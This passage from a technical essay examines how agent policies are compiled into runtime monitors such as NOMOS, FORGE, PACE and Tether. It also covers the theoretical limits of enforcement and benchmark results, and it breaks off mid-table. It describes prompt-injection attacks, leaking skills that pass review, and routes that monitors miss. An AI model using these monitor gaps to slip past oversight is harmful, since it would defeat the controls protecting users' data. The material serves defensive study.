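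Raw agreement between the coders would flatter the result. If two people each labelled 74% of requirements "enforceable" at random, they would still agree 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa  =  (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

With 80% observed agreement, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Hong and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88 for an earlier step, in which a person and a model picked out papers that proposed benchmarks. They did not report a kappa for the judgement that produced the 74%.

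Finally, someone should build the checks to test whether the coders were too optimistic. If independent coders agreed and working checks covered around 80% of ordinary handbooks, companies could reasonably write code first and leave the remainder to judges and managers. If the figure were closer to HIPAA's 20%, code would enforce only the outer limits, and most of the policy would remain in words.

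## Whether the compiled rule says what the sentence said

A rule can count as compiled and still give the wrong result in some cases. The airline policy in τ²-bench contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." *NOMOS* describes two checks for it, one produced by its compiler and one written by hand. Both block a customer from moving from basic economy to a better cabin on the same flights, although another clause of the policy allows that change.

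### Agreement in every state

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for such checks. The text and the rule should reach the same decision on every action, in every state the deployed system can reach. The paper calls this mutual entailment. If N is the natural-language text and P is the formal policy, then:

```
for every reachable state s and every call a:
    P allows a in s    exactly when    N allows a in s
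```

The state includes everything the decision depends on, such as the cabin, the flights already flown and what the customer has confirmed. The check must block exactly the actions that the sentence forbids.

Software can compute what the compiled rule P allows, but someone has to interpret the original text N, so this test can't be run directly. For example, "modified" could cover any change to the booking or only a change of flights. If a language model interprets N, its answer is only probably right, and so is any verdict on P that relies on it. Cases that whoever wrote N never decided are harder, because there is no correct answer for P to match until somebody decides them.

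The paper divides the difficulty into three open problems. The first is to give the text and the rule a shared list of named conditions with fixed meanings, including which data counts as sensitive and which sites count as trusted. Comparing the two is still probabilistic even with that list, so the second is to find out whether a more restricted style of writing would make the comparison reliable. The third is to build a translator that has a limit on how far its rules can depart from the text and can update them as the text changes. Existing translators mostly rely on a single unchecked model call and offer no such limit.

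### One sentence in four passes

The NOMOS compiler shows where interpretation enters and what ordinary code can check afterwards. It handles the basic-economy sentence in four passes:

1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses and records the section each one came from.
2. EXTRACT asks a language model to express the clause as "block when" followed by a condition from a fixed list. The model chooses "the cabin is basic economy" and attaches it to the tool update_reservation_flights. Code then works out from the condition whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. When an earlier version left that choice to the model, some rules blocked exactly the cases the policy permitted.
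3. RESOLVE checks the candidate without using a model. The condition is on the list, the tool exists, and the tool takes the reservation number that the condition needs. No other rule makes a contradictory demand on the same tool.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the rule with its source sentence, along with a report of every candidate that the compiler repaired or rejected.

Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the compiler runs the second pass five times and keeps only the rules that a majority of runs produced. A person must first list the conditions, 34 for three kinds of customer service, and write the code that evaluates each one.

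The basic-economy rule passes every check. The mistake lies in the tool, which changes both flights and cabins, so a rule that covers the whole tool forbids too much. A closer translation would compare the requested flights with the booked ones:

```
compiled:   block if   cabin = basic economy
closer:     block if   cabin = basic economy  AND  new flights ≠ booked flights
```

The developers examined a sample of calls that their rules would have refused in sessions the unguarded agent had completed successfully. This rule accounted for 15 of the refusals, all involving customers who wanted to change only the cabin. At least four of these refusals were mistakes. Most of the other calls may have broken the policy in ways this rule doesn't cover, such as in how the agent presented the price difference.

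The error was also hard to find by comparison, because the hand-written rules refused all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules refused. In one case, a model that reviewed the refusals misread the sentence in the same way. Two encodings of a policy can therefore agree because they share a misreading, and a test that scores one against the other will give both a good score.

### Rules that could not work

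Many of the model's candidates had cruder faults. The table shows what the compiler did with the candidates from the airline and retail policies.

| Fault in the candidate rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| It demands the customer's approval for a lookup | 5 | 0 |
| It reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
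| No tool available to the agent could ever satisfy its condition | 5 | 0 |
| It covers "all tools" and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total with a structural fault | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

After the compiler had also merged duplicates and dropped minority answers, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

The five approval rules would have run, but they would have made customers approve a flight-status lookup, so *NOMOS* goes too far in describing all the faulty candidates as rules that cannot function. A cleaner count comes from a separate test, in which the developers took a fresh set of candidates, switched off all the checks and inspected the resulting rules. Eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could never have worked.

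The worst of these faults came from a reasonable sentence. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation by finding their user ID, either from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. "Every tool" included the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no customer could ever have got past the first step. The compiler keeps a table of the tools that can satisfy each condition, and it removes those tools from the rule:

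```
guarded tools  =  all tools  −  { find_user_id_by_email, find_user_id_by_name_zip }
```

This check examines one rule at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules, where each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. The developers built such a pair, and it loaded without a warning.

These checks are still necessary with a stronger model. When the developers used a frontier model for the second pass, six of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument that the tool didn't have. One of its finished rules would have refused every call to the 14 airline tools, because it required authentication first and the system had no tool for authenticating anyone.

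### When a fact is missing

Prohibitions and preconditions behave differently when the monitor lacks a fact. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition holds. Suppose the agent tries to change a flight before it has looked up the reservation, so the monitor has no record of the cabin:

| Rule | Cabin is basic economy | Cabin is business | Cabin unknown |
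|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: block if the cabin is basic economy | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Precondition: allow only if the record shows another cabin | Block | Allow | Block |

When the monitor doesn't have the cabin value, the prohibition allows the action (it fails open) and the precondition blocks it (it fails closed). The policy's author probably never considered that case. The two rules are equivalent whenever the monitor has the value, so a test that always supplies it can't distinguish them. Failing closed, which is also Cedar's default, is usually the better guess because the agent can look up the reservation and try again. The NOMOS compiler therefore favours preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

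A prohibition can also compile into a rule that never blocks anything. In tests on simulated Slack tasks, the compiler attached the condition "the recipient is unknown" to tools with no argument called "recipient". The condition was false on every call, and all 15 successful attacks got past one of these rules. The developers added a check that finds such rules and replaces the condition with a broader one, "the user did not name this target". The broader condition drops the original clause's exemption for payees already in the transaction history, so it can refuse actions that the clause allows.

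### A rule that did the opposite

A rule can pass all of these checks and still reverse the meaning of its sentence. A telecoms policy required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". A development version of the compiler turned this into a ban on sending a payment request while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

The developers found the mistake by replaying recorded sessions in which the agent, working without any rules, had completed its task, and counting how many of its calls each rule would have blocked. The payment rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The compiler had attached the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44 calls. The developers could therefore remove the condition from payment requests and keep it on the line-restoring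 tool, where it was useful.

A replay like this takes almost no extra work, since the recordings already exist and the check needs no model. But it flags a rule only if the rule would have refused at least 90% of a tool's calls, so it finds rules that make a tool useless and can miss rules that are only occasionally wrong. The airline rules would have refused 31 of the 43 flight-change calls (72%) in successful sessions, mostly because the agent had reused a customer's earlier "yes". This was below the threshold, so the replay raised no flag and the cabin mistake went unnoticed at this stage.

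Counting refusals also can't reveal a rule that is too loose. One travel policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had asked for its title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. During an attack, the rule let the agent create an event the attacker wanted because the user had asked it to send an email, which counted as a change. Another run of the compiler, with the same policy and model, added a condition that would have blocked the event, so chance determined which version a company would have deployed.

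### Checking a translation against its source

Other systems compare the rule with the text more directly. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate a written policy into FORGE's Datalog rules, with no formal guarantee that the translation is correct. They recommend two checks before anyone uses the rules. The coverage check tests whether each requirement in the text is represented by at least one rule, and the faithfulness check tests whether the text justifies each rule. A missing requirement makes the policy too loose, and an unjustified rule makes it too strict. Together, the checks approximate the two directions of mutual entailment.

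These checks work well on a sentence whose parts map neatly onto conditions. The toxic-flow rule described earlier has the same three conditions in the text and in Datalog, so a reviewer can match them one by one. The basic-economy rule would probably pass too, despite its error, because the sentence has a rule and appears to justify it. To find the error, a reviewer also has to read the clause about cabins and know that one tool makes both kinds of change.

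VeriGuard, a system that Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues presented in 2025, uses proof. According to *NOMOS*, it generates policy code together with a contract and keeps revising the code until a verifier proves that it meets the contract. A contract of this kind, known as a Hoare triple, gives what is true before the code runs and what must be true afterwards:

```
{ cabin = basic economy }   check(call)   { result = block }
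```

The proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests can do. But somebody or something has to write the contract from the sentence, and here the contract contains the same mistake as the compiled rule, so a verifier would prove that the code always refuses cabin upgrades. At run time, VeriGuard also uses a model to match the agent's data to the code's inputs, so the proven code can still receive a wrong fact.

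AWS offers translation as part of AgentCore. A customer describes a rule in plain English, and the service drafts it in Cedar, checks it against the definitions of the agent's tools, and warns if it is too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. These warnings catch many accidental errors, but they come from analysing the finished rule, so they would miss the $500 refund mistake described earlier.

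### Tests that adapt to the rule

Tests seem to avoid this problem because each has an expected answer. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates access rules into Rego, the language of the widely used rule engine Open Policy Agent. The pipeline breaks each sentence into a decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose, then generates the code and tests it. It produced a correct policy for 50.3% of 372 sentences, compared with 15.3% when the same model received a single prompt.

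Most of that gap comes from sentences for which the single prompt produced no code. The single prompt produced a rule for only 77 of the 372 sentences, while the pipeline produced one for 206. On the 77 sentences that both translated, the pipeline was correct for 90.9% and the single prompt for 74.0%. The pipeline rejected 166 sentences because it couldn't identify a subject, an action or a resource, although the dataset's annotators had found all three in every sentence.

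"Correct" also meant only that a policy compiled, passed an automatic style check, allowed one test request and refused another. The pipeline wrote those requests from its own breakdown of the sentence, so a misreading at that stage would affect both the code and the tests. It then adjusted the requests to fit the code, adding any fact that the rule required and the "allow" request lacked. If the sentence were "Nurses may read prescriptions" and the generated rule also required the nurse to be on duty, the pipeline would add "on duty" to the request, and the rule would pass. Such a test can show that a rule can allow something, but not that it allows what the sentence allows. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy state that they did not measure equivalence of meaning, and they plan to generate the tests separately.

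Their list of silent errors is more useful than the headline score. A phrase such as "for their team" disappears, and the rule applies to everyone. "The assigned nurse" becomes any nurse. A prohibition becomes a default refusal instead of an explicit ban, which does no harm until another rule grants access. All of these rules compile. To catch some of these errors, the pipeline searches the original sentence for phrases like "their own records" or "pending" and requires a matching condition in the code. With this check, all five rules about ownership had the right condition, compared with two of five from the single prompt. For rules about an item's status, the figures were nine of nine and five of nine. These samples are tiny, and the check works only for phrases that somebody thought to search for, which don't yet include "during business hours".

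### What a block rate measures

When Mondl and colleagues compiled the medical policy into Cedar, the drafting model revised its rules using feedback from Cedar's own tools and a second model. The researchers then replayed recorded sessions of a medical-records agent and counted how many the rules would have blocked. They conclude that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 checks Hong and colleagues wrote by hand, because the rules blocked more sessions than those checks had marked as unsafe. That was true in four of the six test conditions. In the other two, where the agent used basic web requests instead of purpose-built tools, the rules blocked fewer. Mondl and colleagues consider it a stronger result that, in each condition, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the sessions in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. Over all six conditions, the rules blocked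 352 of 358 such sessions.

A single rule that forbids all writing would have blocked all 358 writes. The figure therefore measures how strict the rules are, not how faithful they are to the policy. The policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before any write, and the two rules for this requirement fired more often than any others. If the recorded agents never asked for confirmation, the policy required most of these blocks. But the evaluation doesn't report how many of the writes were permissible, so a reader can't separate correct blocks from excessive ones.

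Some of the published rules seem excessive. The policy lets the agent mark an order as urgent only if the user has said so, and one rule enforces this by blocking the priority "stat", which means immediately, when nobody has asked for urgency. Another rule blocks every priority except "stat". Mondl and colleagues had a model copy it from Hong and colleagues' tools to make the comparison fair, and they acknowledge that it doesn't follow from the policy. Together, the two rules block every priority for a routine order, even "routine", so the order gets through only if the agent leaves the field empty. A search for contradictions would not flag this, because two bans can both hold at once.

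Other rules depart from their sentences in smaller ways. The policy accepts the patient's name and date of birth as a restatement of identity, but a comment in the code describes a check for the record number and date of birth. The rule that limits access to patient care accepts only the exact words "patient care" in a field that the agent fills in, so it would refuse "treatment" and accept "patient care" even when that was false. Another rule implements "stop" after a tool error as a ban on all further tool calls while the last result was an error. If only a successful call can clear that flag, the agent can never continue, as in the authentication deadlock. Replaying old sessions wouldn't reveal this problem, because the recorded calls continue even after one that the rules would have blocked.

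### How far people agree

The evidence suggests that people don't encode rules perfectly, which makes mistakes like these matter more. In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had legally trained participants separately convert the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Checking the participants' work for correct use of the coding language and its conventions made their versions considerably more alike. Differences remained where the Act's grammar was ambiguous or where one provision depended on another, and resolving them took legal judgement. Some questions could not be answered in advance because they depended on the facts of a future case.

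This separates two kinds of disagreement that a compiler's error rate would combine. Some are coding accidents, which software can remove well, as RESOLVE does. Others are differences of interpretation, where a better compiler can only choose among the readings.

An audit by the NOMOS developers gives a rough idea of the proportions. They had a person's hand-written rules and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge 160 calls from the airline and retail tests, a sample that deliberately included many violations. When the model saw only the clauses that the rules encoded, the two agreed about half the time, with a kappa of 0.02, which is hardly better than chance. The developers then checked the 77 disagreements against the transcripts:

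| Cause of the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The model got a fact wrong | 30 |
| The hand-written rules missed a violation | 3 |
| The clause allowed two readings | 43 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

All 43 disagreements about meaning concerned the confirmation rule described earlier. Of these, 24 were about whether one "yes" could cover several changes, and 19 were about what form the confirmation had to take. The developers sorted the cases themselves, and another team might have called some of the readings errors. Still, a company could have removed more than half of the disagreements by rewriting one sentence, without changing its compiler.

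### Keeping a rule tied to its sentence

Since no method guarantees a faithful translation, a company needs to be able to find and correct errors later. The simplest aid is to store the exact source sentence with each rule, as NOMOS does. A clause in one of its office-work policies forbids forwarding a message's contents to an address the user didn't name, but the rule stored with that clause checks whether the message body contains an unfamiliar link. Anyone who reads the two together can see the mismatch. It did little damage because another rule happened to cover the addresses.

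Researchers in law and computing have a stricter version of this idea. In *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (1992), Bench-Capon and Coenen argued that a set of rules should mirror the structure of its source, so that each part of the code corresponds to an identifiable part of the text. This makes the rules easier to check and to update when the law changes. The rules also have to preserve the connections between clauses. The basic-economy rule included the right sentence but not the cabin clause that limits it, which was somewhere else. If the rule had included both, a reviewer could have seen the exception.

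Mondl and colleagues label each rule with its origin, either a section of the policy or a line in the tools' code. A reader can use these labels to discover that the ban on every priority except "stat" has no basis in the policy. A company can use such labels to look for rules nobody asked for.

In the log-only trials that AWS and Google offer, someone has to read the allowed calls as well as the refused ones, because an overly loose rule allows calls it should refuse. A short trial can also miss rare errors. If a rule misjudges one call in a thousand, a trial of 500 calls has about a 61% chance of containing no mistakes (0.999^500).

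When the text changes, stored sentences show which rules need review. The NOMOS developers revised their banking policy once, replacing a demand for separate confirmation with a requirement that the account holder had asked for the change. Only one of the three compiled rules changed. But recompiling a whole document can alter rules whose sentences have not changed. Two runs on the same airline policy produced ten rules the first time and eight the second. A company should therefore recompile only the clauses it has edited, keep the approved rules for the rest, and have a person review any differences between the old and new decisions.

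### What would settle fidelity

The missing evidence is a set of decisions by the people who own the policy. Without seeing the compiled rules, they would read short descriptions of proposed actions and mark each one as allowed, forbidden or not settled by the text. Researchers could then count the forbidden actions that the rules allow separately from the allowed actions that they block. A single block rate would not separate these errors. *NOMOS* cites a published result of roughly this form, in which AgentSpec's developers report that the rules a model wrote for robots and similar agents had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. The rules were seldom wrong when they flagged an action, but they missed more than a quarter of what they should have caught.

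Which cases are tested matters more than how many, because most ordinary actions are far from a rule's boundary. Useful cases come in pairs that differ in one fact, such as refunds of $500 and $501, or a basic-economy customer who changes flights and one who changes only the cabin. Each fact the monitor relies on should also be missing in at least one case, to show whether the rule fails open. Even if the rules match the owners' decisions in all 300 calls randomly sampled from real traffic, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because rules with that error rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty.

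At least two owners should judge every case independently, because their disagreement limits how closely any translation can match their judgments. If two owners disagree on 8% of cases and the compiled rules disagree with each of them on 8% as well, a better compiler would help little, and the company should rewrite the sentences instead. If the owners almost always agree with each other but the rules differ from them in 8% of cases, the problem is in the translation.

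## What a check cannot decide even when the rule is exact

Some rules are impossible for a monitor to apply even after a company has reworded them so that everyone agrees on what they mean. "Delete the customer's file eventually" is clear, but it sets no deadline, so a monitor can never conclude that the agent has broken it. "Open records only to resolve complaints" depends on why the agent opened the record. "Pay only accounts the customer has approved" depends on whether the record of the approval is true. A rule about who may receive an email doesn't cover what the email says, so an agent can follow it and still write something cruel.

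### Rules with no moment of violation

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has no information about the program's future steps or about other runs it might have had. Schneider showed that an enforceable rule must then meet three conditions. If p is the test that a run has to pass:

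```
1.  A system obeys the rule exactly when each of its runs, taken alone, passes p.
2.  If a partial run fails p, every continuation of it fails p too.
3.  If a run fails p, some finite beginning of it already fails p.
```

Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three a safety property. It forbids a definite event. "Never email an outsider after opening a customer record" qualifies, because the violation happens when the agent sends the email, and nothing it does later can undo that. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that access rules based on history belong to this class, so the theory allows for rules like those in Dogwood and FORGE, which depend on earlier events.

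"The agent must eventually delete the customer's file" fails the third condition because, however long the agent has waited, it could still delete the file next. A 30-day deadline creates a definite moment of violation, but Schneider points out that a monitor still can't enforce it by stopping the agent, because time keeps passing. A monitor can formally enforce a deadline counted in steps, such as "within 100 tool calls", by stopping the agent before call 101. This keeps the agent from missing the deadline but doesn't delete the file.

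Stopping a program also can't make anyone perform a duty. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver.

The obvious remedy is a monitor that can do more than stop the agent. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that checks agents' tool calls, notes that monitors that can rewrite or suppress actions can enforce strictly more rules than monitors that can only halt a program. The company doesn't need the agent to delete the customer's file, because a scheduled job can do it on day 29. But the job can still crash, and software can't fulfill some duties, such as obtaining a customer's consent.

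### Rules that compare one run with another

Noninterference, the requirement that changing a secret never changes what an outsider can observe, fails Schneider's first condition. Of the two standard letters described earlier, the first is for customers who have paid and the second is for those who are behind. Suppose the log shows that customer 4417 is behind and received the second letter. An agent that chooses letters by tossing a coin could have produced this log, and so could an agent that chooses by reading the payment record. Only the agent that reads the record reveals the debt. We can't tell from the log which agent produced it, because the log doesn't show what the agent would have sent if the customer had paid.

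As Schneider notes, a monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule. Blocking both letters would prevent it but would also stop harmless mail.

The alternative is to reason about every possible run before the program starts, as the proofs for the language LLMbda do. Schneider leaves compilers and theorem provers out of his result because they reason this way. Such a proof is hard to extend to a whole agent because, as Li and colleagues explain, it needs an adequate model of how the agent behaves in both of the runs it compares. A tool's code doesn't show how the language model chooses the tool's inputs. Researchers can run the agent many times with different secrets, but a finite number of runs can't settle the question.

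### Whether an agent could ever obtain a right

A monitor can check whether an agent currently holds a permission by looking in a table. A security team often wants to know whether the agent could ever obtain the permission through some sequence of grants. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can answer this for every access-control system.

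Their model is a table with a row for each user or process and a column for each thing they may act on. Each cell lists the rights that the row's owner has over that thing. Commands change the table. A command first tests whether certain rights are present, and can then add or remove rights and create or destroy users and objects. A simple command for sharing customer records would be:

```
share(owner, helper, record):
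    if    owner has "own" on record
    then  give helper "read" on record
```

A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that lacked it. To show that no general test for leaks exists, Harrison and colleagues made the table simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program. Each row of the table stands for a square of the machine's tape, rights stand for the symbols on the tape, and commands carry out the machine's moves. One particular right appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so none can decide for every table whether the right leaks. A platform on which agents create sub-agents and pass permissions to them has the same kinds of operations.

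Several restricted systems escape the theorem:

- **Each command makes only one change.** An algorithm can then decide whether a right leaks. Few real systems are this simple, since creating a file and recording its owner already takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a faulty assumption in the analysis of how hard this case is.
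- **No command creates users or objects.** The question is decidable, but the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.
- **The rules for passing on rights have a suitable form.** The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* cites a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, in which the answer takes time proportional to the system's size.

Harrison and colleagues also stress that the theorem doesn't rule out proving that one particular system is safe. A company can make that proof easy by choosing the right design. For example, under the fixed ceiling Zhang and Zhang propose, nothing can add a right outside the ceiling, so nobody has to search for a sequence that would leak one.

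The result of a check still depends on which people are trusted. An owner can always give a right away, so Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted users from the table before testing for leaks. If one of those users is a manager who approves every request, a right will pass the test even though an agent can get it by asking the manager.

### The same read, for care or for curiosity

Suppose an employee handling customer 4417's complaint asks the agent to open the customer's record. The next day, another employee asks for the same record because the customer is a neighbour. The agent makes the same tool call both times, but a rule that allows access "only to resolve complaints" permits the first read and forbids the second.

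Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) define an action as being for a purpose if someone chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. The plan doesn't have to succeed, so a doctor who sends an X-ray to a specialist is acting for the purpose of treatment even if the specialist learns nothing from it. Their formal model, a Markov decision process, contains the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and a score for how well each result serves the purpose.

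For example, suppose that opening record 4417 raises the chance of resolving the complaint from 40% to 90%, so a good plan would include opening it. If the agent then opens record 4418, which takes time and leaves the chance at 90%, the complaint can't justify the second read, and an auditor can reject that excuse. But if the employee handling the complaint is also the curious neighbour, a plan to help and a plan to snoop would both begin by opening record 4417, and the log would be consistent with either.

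Adding a "purpose" field to the request doesn't solve this. In the Cedar version of the medical policy, the agent itself fills in "patient care", so the field records only what the agent claims. PACE, by Li and colleagues, makes the claim harder to forge by deriving the permitted purpose, resource, arguments, budget and expiry time from the authenticated user's request. Nothing the model writes can widen these limits. The field then reliably records what the user asked for, but the curious neighbour can still give the same reason as anyone else.

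A company can instead replace the motive with circumstances it can check. It could allow the read only if the employee has an open case for that customer, and later audit reads that never contributed to a reply. This would stop the second employee in the example. It would not stop someone with both a genuine case and a private interest, and it would block a colleague helping informally.

### Who says the customer agreed?

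Even when a rule is exact and the engine applies it correctly, the facts it uses can be wrong. Palumbo and colleagues explain that FORGE's rules rely on the declared meaning of each fact, regardless of how the fact was obtained. If nobody marks a vendor's document as untrusted, an email prompted by that document doesn't count as tainted, so the toxic-flow rule allows it to be sent and the log shows no sign of a problem.

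The monitor in *NOMOS* takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. In the banking tests, agents issued a call that targeted the attacker's account or used the attacker's password in 240 attacked runs, and the monitor refused every such call.

The software still has to interpret the user's messages. NOMOS counts a file as named by the user if its identifier appears in the request. In one run, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, and NOMOS blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which NOMOS allowed because the request included a numbered list, and the "1" in that list matched the file's identifier. NOMOS also looks for verbs such as "update" or "pay" to decide whether the user has asked for a change. It blocked a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" was not one of those verbs.

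Tool results can mislead the monitor too. The banking rule allows payments to anyone in the transaction history. *NOMOS* warns that an outsider who can get an entry into that history, for instance by sending the customer money, would count as a known payee without planting any instructions. AgentDojo's attacks only edit text in existing records, so the test results don't measure this risk. A stricter rule could count only people the customer has already paid, ignore recent entries, or require the customer to confirm.

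Signatures help when someone might alter a fact in transit. Under PAuth, for example, the agent can't change the balance that Citi reports. But a signature shows only where a fact came from. If a clerk wrongly records that customer 4417 agreed to share a file, the company's system will still sign that record.

### What a review in advance can justify

Companies would like to review an add-on once, before they install it, and then let it run without further checks. Li and colleagues ask when such a review is enough. Their example is a skill, a reusable package of code and written instructions for an agent. The code always calls send_email(body), and the instructions tell the model how to write the body. Two versions of the skill have identical code and interfaces, but one uses a fixed template for the body and the other tells the model to include a password from the conversation.

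Let A be the safe version and B the leaking one, and let J be the verdict of the review. The argument runs:

```
J(A) = J(B)                        so the company treats A and B alike
If it drops the check for both     B can leak
If it must prevent leaks           it has to keep checking both
```

The proof is short because it assumes that the review gives both versions the same verdict and that the attacker can bring about a situation in which B leaks. The first assumption holds if the review covers only the code. A reviewer who also reads the instructions may notice the difference, unless the attacker words the instructions so that the reviewer's method misses it.

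Li and colleagues also describe a case in which a review is enough. A company can safely drop the runtime check if analysts can prove that the secret doesn't affect the model's choice of inputs, what the tool sends, or whether it sends anything. The theorem therefore only rules out replacing the runtime check with a review that can't tell the two versions apart.

PACE checks each call just before it runs, when the email's text, its recipient, the user's request and the record of what the agent has read are available. In one test, an automated attacker had up to 50 attempts at each of 30 goals outside the user's request. It reached 21 of them against an unprotected agent and none against PACE. With only 30 goals, the attacker's true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%.

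The proofs cover a stricter version of PACE than the one in this test. PACE checks both whether a call is authorised and whether untrusted or protected data could reach an unsafe effect through it. The tested version can restore an authorised call that the data check has blocked, so it loses the guarantee that the two checks stay separate. The stricter version also depends on premises that no automatic check establishes, including the labels on data, the list of each tool's effects and the translation of the user's request into permissions. PACE's verifier recomputes each decision using the same labels and lists as the component it checks, so both will miss the same things.

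### Harm inside a permitted act

In one travel test in *NOMOS*, an agent emailed the user's passport and credit-card numbers to an address that the user had named. The written policy forbade this only when the user had not named the address. The compiled rule matched the policy, so the monitor allowed the email. The company could ban passport numbers in emails altogether, but then the agent couldn't send one to a hotel that needs it.

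Some harm doesn't involve a tool call. Several successful attacks in the same tests only made the agent recommend a particular place to the user, and NOMOS does not govern what an agent says. PACE checks the agent's final reply, but it looks for protected data, so a dishonest recommendation would pass.

Sistla and colleagues accept a similar limit for Tether. An agent with permission to edit a program may break no rule about labels, files or networks, yet write code that does something harmful. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in the main test, but that test left out cases where a language model had to inspect the content. They report that such cases made up 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in another. It is unclear from the paper whether these are shares of all runs or only of those outside the main test.

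They suggest adding a trusted classifier that identifies what the action does from its content. Tether could then apply its rules to the classifier's output, but its guarantees would hold only when the classifier was right. For code, a company can also require tests and a human reviewer. The classifier, the tests and the reviewer can all miss a harmful change that looks ordinary.

### Routes the monitor does not cover

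Schneider's example rule, "no sending after reading a file", looks complete, but it captures what its author meant only if "sending" includes every way a message can leave the system, and some of those may be hard to find. OpenAI's package service, the `ping` exemption in Claude Code and Copilot's handling of the Sent Items folder were all cases where a restriction covered some routes and missed another.

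A monitor can block activity it can't track. Tether's main test excluded runs that used background processes or databases, because Sistla and colleagues had not yet modelled what happens inside them. With extra rules forbidding both, Tether could intercept another 36.3% of runs in one benchmark and 71.5% in the other, but it would not determine whether those runs were harmful. An agent whose job requires a database would therefore need an exception or a better monitor.

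Engineers can also search for gaps systematically. To test Tether's tracing, Sistla and colleagues generate chains of file operations whose correct labels they know. They carry out each step through a randomly chosen system mechanism and check whether Tether assigns the same labels. They also have an adversarial agent attempt ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether, and each successful bypass exposed a specific fault that they could fix.

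The final 0% applies only to routes that Tether already models. Another language model screened the agent's proposed actions and discarded any that were out of scope before they reached Tether. The experiment is good evidence that the tracing improved, but it can't show how many routes the designers overlooked.

### What would show that a limit can move

Schneider's result, the undecidability of access control and the PACE argument are theorems, so a better monitor cannot overturn them. Engineers can only change the conditions they assume, for example by letting a monitor delete files itself, by setting a fixed limit on rights, or by giving reviewers evidence that separates a safe skill from a leaking one. Richer records can expose more false excuses about purpose, but two people with different motives can still leave identical logs. Missing facts and unwatched routes are engineering problems,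 while detecting harmful content depends on how well models and people can judge it.

To measure a monitor's coverage, a company could give outside testers harmless marked data and ask them to get it out by any route, with nobody filtering their attempts. The main measure is how often the data gets out without an entry in the monitor's log. If new teams keep finding new routes after each round of repairs, the design is probably too open for the monitor to cover every route.

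To check facts, auditors could draw a random sample of the entries that led the monitor to allow an action and verify each one at its source. They would ask whether customers had agreed and whether file owners had made their files public. An audit that only compared the monitor's log with the database would miss the clerk's mistake.

To test how well auditors can judge purpose, researchers need cases where they already know the real reason. They could use invented records and assign some volunteers a genuine complaint, some a reason to snoop, and some both, then give auditors only the logs. The volunteers with both would be the most informative, because circumstantial checks are weakest in those cases.

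The test for content should use pairs of permitted actions that differ only in what they say or what their code does, one harmless and one harmful. People who know how the judge works should write new pairs after each improvement to it. If the judge keeps catching the harmful action without rejecting the harmless one, companies can rely on it for more of these decisions. If its accuracy drops with every new set, high-stakes content will still need a human reader.

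## What each approach costs in blocked work and missed violations

A monitor makes a mistake when it blocks an action the policy allows or lets through one the policy forbids. Researchers mostly measure these mistakes indirectly, by counting how many tasks the agent finishes, how many of its actions break a rule and how many attacks succeed.

Most of the figures come from two benchmarks introduced earlier, τ²-bench and AgentDojo. τ²-bench simulates customer-service tasks and mainly checks whether the bookings or orders end up in the right state. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes a release with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 tests with planted instructions.

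The table gives Palumbo and colleagues' results for FORGE, Hong and colleagues' results for their simple checks, and Sistla and colleagues' results for Tether. *NOMOS* provides the results for its own system and second-hand results for CaMeL.

| Design | Test | Agent model | Result without → with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | τ²-bench, airline | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged | Task success 74.7% → 81.5% |
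| FORGE | τ²-bench, retail | The same three | Task success 86.3% → 87.4% |
| NOMOS | τ²-bench, airline | gemma-4-26B | Changes that break the policy 66.3% → 2.6% |
| NOMOS | τ²-bench, retail | gemma-4-26B | Changes that break the policy 30.8% → 6.9% |
| Simple checks | τ²-bench, airline | GPT-5 | Task success 68% → 70% |
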